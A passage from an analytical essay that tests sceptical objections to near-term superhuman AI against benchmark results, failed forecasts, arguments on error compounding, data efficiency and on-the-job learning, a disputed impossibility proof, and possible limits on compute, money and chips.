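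Calibration on the exam has also improved, which matters because critics often complain that models are wrong with great confidence. Each model states how sure it is of each answer, and the organisers measure how far this confidence departs from its actual accuracy. This calibration error was above 80 for the models tested when the exam came out. It is 39 for the model now in first place and 20 for the runner-up.

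The exam's organisers rightly warn that even high accuracy would not by itself suggest that AI can do research on its own. Rising scores refute the argument that superhuman AI is far off because models fail such questions, but they don't establish that it is near.

### Weaknesses that remain

Critics can still point to weaknesses in current systems, most of them visual. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on 522 questions about things that a picture or short video implies without showing, such as whether a car could fit between two parked ones or why a person has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 55.4%, according to Scale Labs, but the difference is too small to call a real improvement. On the video questions, Astra scored 51.1%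 and people scored 91.9%, so Marcus's prediction about films could still prove correct.

The gap is real, though the test's design probably widens it a little. Reviewers threw out any question on which they disagreed and kept only 522 of 3,466, so the people in the test answered questions on which people agree. Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures, so its score with them can't have come from guessing based on the wording.

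Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 failures by cause. Over half were errors about something visible, such as the size of an object or the way a person was facing. Another 41% concerned things the viewer has to infer, such as a motive or an object hidden behind another. Only 5% were errors of logic. More reasoning helped unevenly. When the testers raised Astra's reasoning effort one step, its accuracy on questions about what had happened before the scene fell by 14 points. Tools that let a model zoom and crop brought the best score to 59.3% on a subset of the questions, but they did not reduce errors in which the model takes two things that overlap in a flat image to be next to each other in space. Guo and colleagues say that zooming cannot recover lost depth. However, people were looking at the same flat images, so the difficulty must lie in how the models interpret them.

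They conclude that scaling has so far left this ability behind. Their own results make that hard to accept without qualification. These are the scores, in per cent, of the three latest versions they tested in each of three model families:

| Model family | Oldest of the three | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.8, 5, 5.5) | 23.5 | 30.5 | 44.6 |
| GPT Sol (5.6, 6, 6.1) | 30.0 | 31.2 | 46.6 |
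| Gemini Flash (3.6, 3.7, 3.8) | 31.9 | 39.8 | 41.6 |

The effort settings differ slightly, but the trend is clear. Clark (2026) goes further in *Import AI 476*, noting that many people expected visual reasoning to require a different kind of system, with an explicit model of space, and that language models are doing surprisingly well without it. A score of 54% is weak support for that, since a method that will stall at 70% might also reach it.

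Another persistent fault is unreliability. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 elementary prompts, such as one asking how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average falls to 85.8% when a model has to be right every time, on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The team kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly, so the results overstate how often models fail at simple things in general. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google also reports significant progress over the past six months.

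Systems perform much worse on whole jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid remote work, the best system scores 21.25%, according to Scale Labs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, a skill that no exam measures well. He treats this as a reason to worry more about AI, and a weakness can indeed make a system more dangerous.

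### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Optimists about AI progress have a poor record too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 demand for radiologists had risen. Software did become good at parts of reading scans, which was the work Hinton had in mind, but radiologists also advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the result. Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole profession from one ability without explaining the connection, much as critics dismiss a distant danger because a current system fails at some task.

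Forecasts for self-driving cars went wrong in a different way. In 2019 Musk, who had a financial interest in selling Teslas, said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. General Motors later gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said that self-driving was nowhere near finished. He said that few driverless cars were in service and that people in remote centres were often ready to help them.

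Stanford HAI's 2026 report, by contrast, says that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records. The two judgements are partly compatible, because companies put many driverless cars on the road by choosing where they drive and keeping staff on call, and a car that works under those conditions cannot yet replace a human driver everywhere. Sceptics about driverless cars were right for years, and they reasoned soundly that a driver must cope with rare situations, of which ordinary driving supplies few examples. But anyone who inferred that the cars would never carry large numbers of paying passengers was wrong.

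Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more recent forecast that missed. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Later that year he defended the forecast as true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He had not limited the forecast that way when he made it, although some listeners thought he was talking about Anthropic.

These misses don't cancel out the sceptics' errors. Most of the failed sceptical claims said that a model could not do a well-defined task, while most of the failed optimistic ones said that a whole occupation, or most of the world, would change by a certain date. Someone who expected fast progress on tests and slow change in workplaces would have done better than either side. This is more relevant to the impact objection than to premise 1.

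### When a present weakness is good evidence

A weakness in current systems deserves weight when it has persisted through large gains elsewhere and there is a known reason for it. Persistence alone is weak evidence, since it may only mean that nobody has tried hard to fix the weakness, and a reason alone can mislead, as Ng's and LeCun's did. The weaknesses of driverless cars met both conditions for most of a decade, and the sceptics were right to be cautious.

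Visual reasoning only partly meets the conditions. Scores are low but rising with each generation. In The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, researchers propose that the cause is a "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that models turn what they see into language before they reason about it and lose detail. If that is correct, progress should slow on questions about depth and position, which are hard to put into words, while other visual scores keep climbing. The depth errors that remained after zooming fit this prediction, but they come from a single study. Results from a few more generations of models would settle whether the prediction holds.

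The strongest current candidate is probably that models cannot keep learning after training. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom, who is no sceptic about AI risk, told an interviewer in 2026 that using current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. This weakness has persisted through every improvement in test scores because a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. It also passes step 2 of the argument better than a failure to judge parking spaces, since a long research project depends on remembering what went wrong last week. Developers have partial remedies. Vellum reports that Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work during a long programming job. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, a change in how the model carries its work forward helped raise its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according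 to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A critic who relies on this weakness therefore needs to argue that notes are a poor substitute for learning and that developers will not soon find a better one.

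## Whether the present method has a ceiling

AI researchers, cognitive scientists and commentators have pointed to weaknesses that they think more scaling will not fix. Yann LeCun made the most precise argument, which he expressed as a formula.

### Errors that multiply

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each token based on the ones before it. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), LeCun argued in 2023 that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. By the same formula, a model that makes one error per 100 steps completes a 500-step task without error about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). With one error per 10,000 steps, it completes a 10,000-step task about 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000). To complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate,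 it has to make errors one-tenth as often.

The formula holds if every step is equally risky, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the whole run. Errors may instead make later errors more likely, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads at every later step and may lead it further astray. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compared the number of errors that models made over a passage with the number they would make if earlier errors did not lead to later ones, and found that errors do accumulate, though the models it tested are several generations old. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the process with a simple equation. If a step that follows only correct steps fails with probability q, then step t of a real run fails with probability of about q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where c is the influence of earlier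 errors. If q is one in 10,000 and c is 0.001, the risk at step 5,000 is nearly 150 times the risk at the first step. These values are only illustrative, since the paper offers the equation as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

The independence assumption can also fail in a way that makes success more likely, if the model corrects its own mistakes. Suppose it errs at 1% of steps but later corrects 99 of every 100 errors. Only one step in 10,000 then leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing 500 steps successfully rises from under 1% to 95%. The argument therefore depends on how well models correct themselves. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends a version of LeCun's argument, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That is reasonable when every token of an answer must be correct. In a long piece of reasoning, however,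 only the conclusion must be correct, and a model can write that an earlier line was wrong and start again.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence, which is hard to reconcile with errors accumulating steadily. It also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, repeated attempts would produce only failures, yet the most common answer among several attempts tends to be more accurate than a single attempt. This second argument is weaker, because the most common answer can be right even when most attempts fail, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones agree.

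Developers can also make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. At a success rate of 0.7%, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success, provided there is a way to recognise it. Recent systems do much of this checking themselves. According to ARC Prize, when GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to model the guards' patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, says that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. If a run of that length takes a million steps, one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps would leave it no realistic chance of success.

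But mathematics and programming are the fields where mistakes are easiest to detect. A model that misinterprets what its user wants may get no sign of the error until the task is over. LeCun's formula is a good reason for caution about long tasks of that kind, but it does not show that the method has a ceiling.

### Whether text holds enough of the world

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to yield a working model of the physical world. He points out that a small child takes in far more data through the eyes than a language model takes in as text. His failed prediction about the object on a table was one application of this argument.

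Patel does a similar calculation in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and gets the opposite result. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Counting everything the person sees and feels raises the figure to tens to hundreds of billions, still far below the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. He and LeCun disagree mainly because raw signals from the eye contain far more data than any summary of what the person saw. Patel adds that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so a rich stream of sights or sounds can't be what makes people intelligent. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because blind people still handle objects and move around, and LeCun could answer that people learn how the world works by acting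 on it.

Robots provide better evidence for his view. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended physical tasks even with millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. The poor visual reasoning scores in the previous section are also consistent with his view. Leading models now train on images too, but according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, their pretraining data includes far less good visual material than text. More such material might help, or the method might suit text better than the physical world.

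This evidence is less relevant to the risk argument than LeCun's conclusion suggests. The work that matters for premise 2 (runaway progress) is AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. A system that cannot clear a table could still be good at AI research.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, another AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns limited experience into new skills. He thinks most tests of AI measure the wrong thing, because a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence when developers can produce it at almost any task by supplying enough practice. On his view, a model could pass every existing exam and still fail at a job that nobody had prepared it for. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person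 can.

Testing this claim requires problems that practice does little to help solve. The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles that require only basic notions such as objects and counting. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version has the same format, but its puzzles more often combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, learn how the game behaves, figure out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

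ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency directly, by counting the actions a player takes. Before release, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. People can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

Models' scores depend heavily on the software through which they play. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The other set-up, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. These are Astra's scores in per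 cent, at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In the same set-up, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is a very large gain. Many news reports, including TNW's at first, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different set-up.

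The table also shows how much of the earlier failure came from forgetting. Astra does better at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for Sol. Once Sol could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own set-up, but this figure deserves caution because it comes from a vendor describing its own product.

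ARC Prize considers the standard set-up the fair way to compare models and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people playing a game remember what they were thinking one move ago.

The number of actions Astra needed is the result hardest to reconcile with Chollet's argument. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted, as Chollet's 2025 view also implied, that even a system able to solve the games would need much more exploration than a person. In its post, ARC Prize describes the result as a material milestone.

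The result does not fully refute Chollet, because it counts only actions taken during the game, while his definition also considers what a system already knew and how much it had practiced. Adults bring years of experience to the games, but far less than Astra got from training on a vast quantity of text and problems. A critic can therefore argue that Astra learns quickly because, after so much training, few games are really new to it. If that were the whole explanation, Astra should do much worse on problems further from its training. ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle this, since its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance.

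ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that it is AGI. Chollet was among those who reviewed that statement before it came out. The foundation is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. But present methods have now produced an efficient learner, at least within a session and for problems of a limited kind, so the distinction between skill and learning no longer supports a confident claim that they cannot.

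### The data gap

Over a whole training run, by contrast, Patel's figures imply that a leading model sees at least 50,000 times as many words as a person does before adulthood, and perhaps a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's earlier life count as practice.

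*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a commentator's forum post from November 2025, gives another example in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The program first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. That is more than 2,500 times the 23 years of practice a professional would have had by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. The post also repeats a conjecture by some top players that they began to beat AlphaStar by learning its habits over repeated matches, while it could not adapt to them.

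One possible reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so people start with a large advantage. Dwarkesh Podcast answers that the human genome is about three gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied a good learning procedure, but the genome is too small to hold what a trained network stores. Evolution also wouldn't explain why a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

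Another reply is that larger models learn more from each token, and the human brain has more connections than any model has parameters. Patel tests this against the scaling laws, which are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known version, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, has this form:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below. A and B are constants, while α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. Because the terms add, an infinitely large model would remove the size term, A/N^α, and leave the data term, B/D^β, unchanged. If a developer splits a training budget optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. Without the size term, the data term could grow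 1.82 times before the model got any worse, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which would still leave a gap of many thousands.

This is a strong argument that size alone will not enable models to learn as humans do. It does not apply to a new algorithm, since the equation only describes how existing ones behave. It also concerns only learning during training, and a model that learns slowly in training can still learn quickly from what a user shows it.

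Patel himself largely answers the question of whether the gap matters. A person who had to read every public programming project before writing any code would never find work, but a developer can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses. The forum post draws a much stronger conclusion from the same gap, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand. Part of its case was that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but by July 2026 OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

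Poor data efficiency would limit AI systems most where examples are scarce and cannot be manufactured. The post mentions psychotherapy and confidential negotiations, of which few recordings exist. Such gaps could for some time keep a system from outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work. They are less of an obstacle to automating AI research, which produces plenty of code and measurements.

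### Learning on the job

A person who learns slowly can still become an expert over years of work, but current models cannot, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why developers do not leave them adjustable. A neural network stores information across all its connections, so training it on something new overwrites some of what it learned before. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly and separately in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

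In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel made this weakness the centre of his case against early AGI (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for his own production work. He concluded that large companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get the models to do ordinary human work, not because managers were stodgy. He did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view of the problem on Patel's podcast. In other interviews that year, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy also criticised models for not learning from experience. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026.

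AI companies spend heavily on training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel (2025) later argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this makes no sense if a system that learns like a person is close, because such a system could pick up these skills at work. The spending does suggest that developers were not counting on an imminent breakthrough. But a company might reasonably pay for a product it can sell this year even if it expects something better the year after.

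Dwarkesh Podcast sets out the leading companies' different answer. A model can learn within a session from whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A new employee may need six months to become useful, and if a model could hold six months of work in its context, it would not have to change its parameters. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this, since it performed much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

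In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains why this may not be enough. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he had never published, and it correctly named him as the author but could not explain how it had identified him. Lee argues that models acquire such implicit knowledge in training and have no reliable way to acquire more afterwards. Human scientists develop hunches as they look at their data, while a model with fixed parameters has to rely on what fits into its context. For leading models, that limit had been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years.

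ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of Lee's argument because its games have fixed rules, which a player can describe fully in notes. Astra kept such notes in a compact notation of its own, recording rules, coordinates and plans. A chemist's feeling that an experiment is about to go wrong is much harder to write down. A fairer test would give a model months of data from an unfamiliar field and measure whether its judgement improved as much as a person's, including on matters that neither could explain.

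By November 2026 Patel had nevertheless changed his mind about how soon AI would match human experts. In a video essay of 13 November, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he says that AI systems as good as the best people at AI research are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He also predicts in the essay that AI systems will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists him among several people who brought their forecasts forward after METR, which measures AI abilities, reported on AI's contribution to research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz suspects that many of them were belatedly taking earlier evidence into account.

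In his June essay on the data gap, Patel left open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could still solve the remaining research problems. He now thinks they can. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models improved dramatically because a computer could check their answers and they could practise thousands of times. On this view, models still learn less efficiently than people, but developers can automate AI research without fixing that first, and the automated researchers may then fix it.

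One of Patel's earlier points counts against this. He had argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that being able to check an answer is not enough, because a model also needs a copy of the task that it can attempt many times at little cost. He used this to explain why models had been slow to learn to operate websites. Anyone can check whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Much of AI research meets this condition, since a model can run thousands of small experiments. But training a leading model is too expensive to repeat that often, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

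The fact that AI systems don't learn on the job is therefore a better objection to claims that they will soon replace most workers than to claims that they will soon do AI research.

### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the boldest objection. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij is a cognitive scientist, and her co-authors include computer scientists. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, which leaves open that a machine could think in principle, but they claim that finding the right program takes an impossible amount of time and data.

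The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It runs as follows:

1. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it.
2. From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. She need not succeed every time. Both her chance of success and the program's margin over chance only have to be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation.
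3. A separate problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, supplies examples of inputs with the label 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows out of all proportion as the inputs get longer.
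4. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If it did not, none does.
5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Ingenia has no fast method.

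Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because nobody has tested them strictly enough. They add that breaking the problem into parts would not help, because a feasible way to build and join the parts would be a feasible way to build the whole.

The problem is in step 4, where D changes its meaning, as the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). D is the distribution of human behaviour in step 1, but in step 4 it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, without any contradiction. For there to be a contradiction, Ingenia's method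 would have to work on every such distribution. Ingenia doesn't need a method like that, and researchers have known since the 1980s that none can exist.

Guerzhoy shows the mistake by applying the same proof to easier tasks. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so he can replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, but machines learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine could learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

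Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution. People can follow step-by-step procedures, for instance, and some procedures, such as those used in cryptography, produce output that is practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people can hold little in their heads, so they do long calculations on paper. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and it is no longer a natural problem if they don't. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for how some learning methods suit some kinds of data especially well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

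Even a sound version of the theorem would not refute most of the risk argument, because the theorem is about imitating people. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like one, and reinforcement learning rewards results even when a person would have reached them differently. A system could therefore differ from people in countless situations, as van Rooij and colleagues expect, and still design AI better than people do.

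## Whether compute, power, data and money will run short

Developers have improved their models largely by multiplying what they spend on them, and they cannot keep doing so forever. Some critics therefore expect progress to slow when chips, electricity, data or money run short. They accept that the present method works but doubt that its growth can continue, so a better model next year would not answer their objection. Tim Dettmers (2025), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes this argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He urges people to use AI agents "or be left behind". He writes that he believes in scaling laws and expects more scaling to improve performance, but he doesn't think the world can supply much more of it.

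Some people who expect superhuman AI soon also expect the inputs to AI progress to run short. *The case for AGI by 2030*, part of a careers guide, says that investment in compute and algorithmic research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. It concludes that either AI systems will soon be able to accelerate progress themselves, or progress will probably slow a great deal. The two sides disagree about how capable AI will be when the inputs run short.

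### Equal gains, multiplied costs

As a rule of thumb, a model improves by about the same amount each time its developer multiplies training compute by the same factor. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the model before, according to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* The Chinchilla equation in the previous section gives a similar figure. Halving the distance between a model's loss and the floor takes about 90 times the compute if the developer splits its budget optimally between model size and data. Halving it again takes another 90-fold increase, to more than 8,000 times the original amount.

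Suppose training compute grows by a factor g each year, and a dollar buys h times as much compute each year. Spending then has to grow by g/h a year, and the time between a one-billion-dollar training run and a one-trillion-dollar run is:

years = log(1,000) / log(g/h)

If compute grows fivefold a year and chip prices stay the same, a training run would cost a trillion dollars in 4.3 years. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending would grow 3.6-fold a year and reach that level in 5.4 years, only a little over a year later. If spending then stops growing, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and the next fivefold increase would take almost five years instead of one.

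*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a similar calculation for the data centres used to train the largest models. If compute kept growing at its recent pace of 3.55-fold a year, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post describes the first figure as borderline plausible and the second as unlikely to be financed unless AI had become much more capable by then. If budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

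### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Ord argues that the recent gains came from methods that are cheap only at first. Developers improved reasoning models by spending more on reinforcement learning and letting the models reason for longer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. One showed how the scores changed with more reinforcement learning and the other with more inference compute, each over a roughly 100-fold range.

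A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is roughly half the first, matching the first would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Ord checks the estimate against o1's successor, o3. The two models' scores on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He also finds that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matches o1's scores with a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but that comparison adds little evidence because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

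To estimate how much more reinforcement learning a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take, Ord uses a finding from two earlier studies that 1,000 times more inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times more training compute. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, gives a million times more reinforcement learning. He thinks so much is needed because a model learns very little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

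Such poor returns were still worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that spending on the two was equal for its Grok 4 model by July 2025. In November 2025 Ord thought the other leading developers were close to that level, with room for perhaps another 10-fold or 100-fold increase. A millionfold increase over Grok 4 would take a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity.

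Developers can still buy better results with inference compute, but inference, unlike training, costs them money every time someone uses the model. If a model needs 30 times as much reasoning to reach its best scores, each use at that level costs about 30 times as much.

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so fast progress in 2026 is not evidence against his forecast. He thinks scaling will still matter, maybe half as much as before, and allows that someone may find a new way to use more compute. He also warns that scores which ignore cost may keep rising because developers spend more on each attempt, and that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that a computer can check. These qualifications are sensible, but they make his forecast hard to test unless people compare models at equal cost.

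### How long the high prices last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes how long the added expense lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

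Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The cost falls because chips get cheaper, models learn to reason more concisely, and developers use large models to train smaller ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and that models below some size may be unable to do general work, however well developers train them.

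This is a good answer to the claim that advanced AI will stay expensive, but a weaker answer to the claim that progress will slow. Prices are falling for abilities that some model already has, and distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Ord is concerned about the cost of the next ability. High prices might limit developers to a few copies of the first system able to do AI research, but if Epoch AI's trend holds, they could afford many more within a year or two.

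Epoch AI's doubts about the 10,000-fold figure do more to weaken Ord's argument. The figure comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and developers had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was cheap. In one study of smaller training runs, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope of the gains. If the results in Ord's charts improved by the same amount, reinforcement learning would yield at least as much as inference compute, and the millionfold increase would shrink to about a thousandfold. That would still be very expensive, but the estimate depends heavily on algorithms from 2024 and early 2025.

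### The physical limits of chips

Dettmers argues from hardware that a chip has to move data to where it calculates as well as do the calculation. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient, but moving data gets harder with distance, and a larger memory is on average farther away. This is why a processor's larger caches are slower than the small ones next to its core, even though both use the same technology. Dettmers says an engineer could fit far more calculating units on a chip, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough for them to be useful.

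Dettmers claims that GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, peaked in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have made one-off improvements. They added circuits specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, placed faster memory beside the processor, and cut the precision of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Precision can't keep halving for long. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

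As long as chips improved exponentially, the exponential growth in compute that scaling requires raised developers' costs only moderately each year. Without those improvements, developers have to pay for the full increase, and in December 2025 Dettmers estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. Applying the same argument to an intelligence explosion, he says a superintelligence could do little to improve chips or network designs that are already near their physical optimum, and would still have to wait for factories to develop and test new memory.

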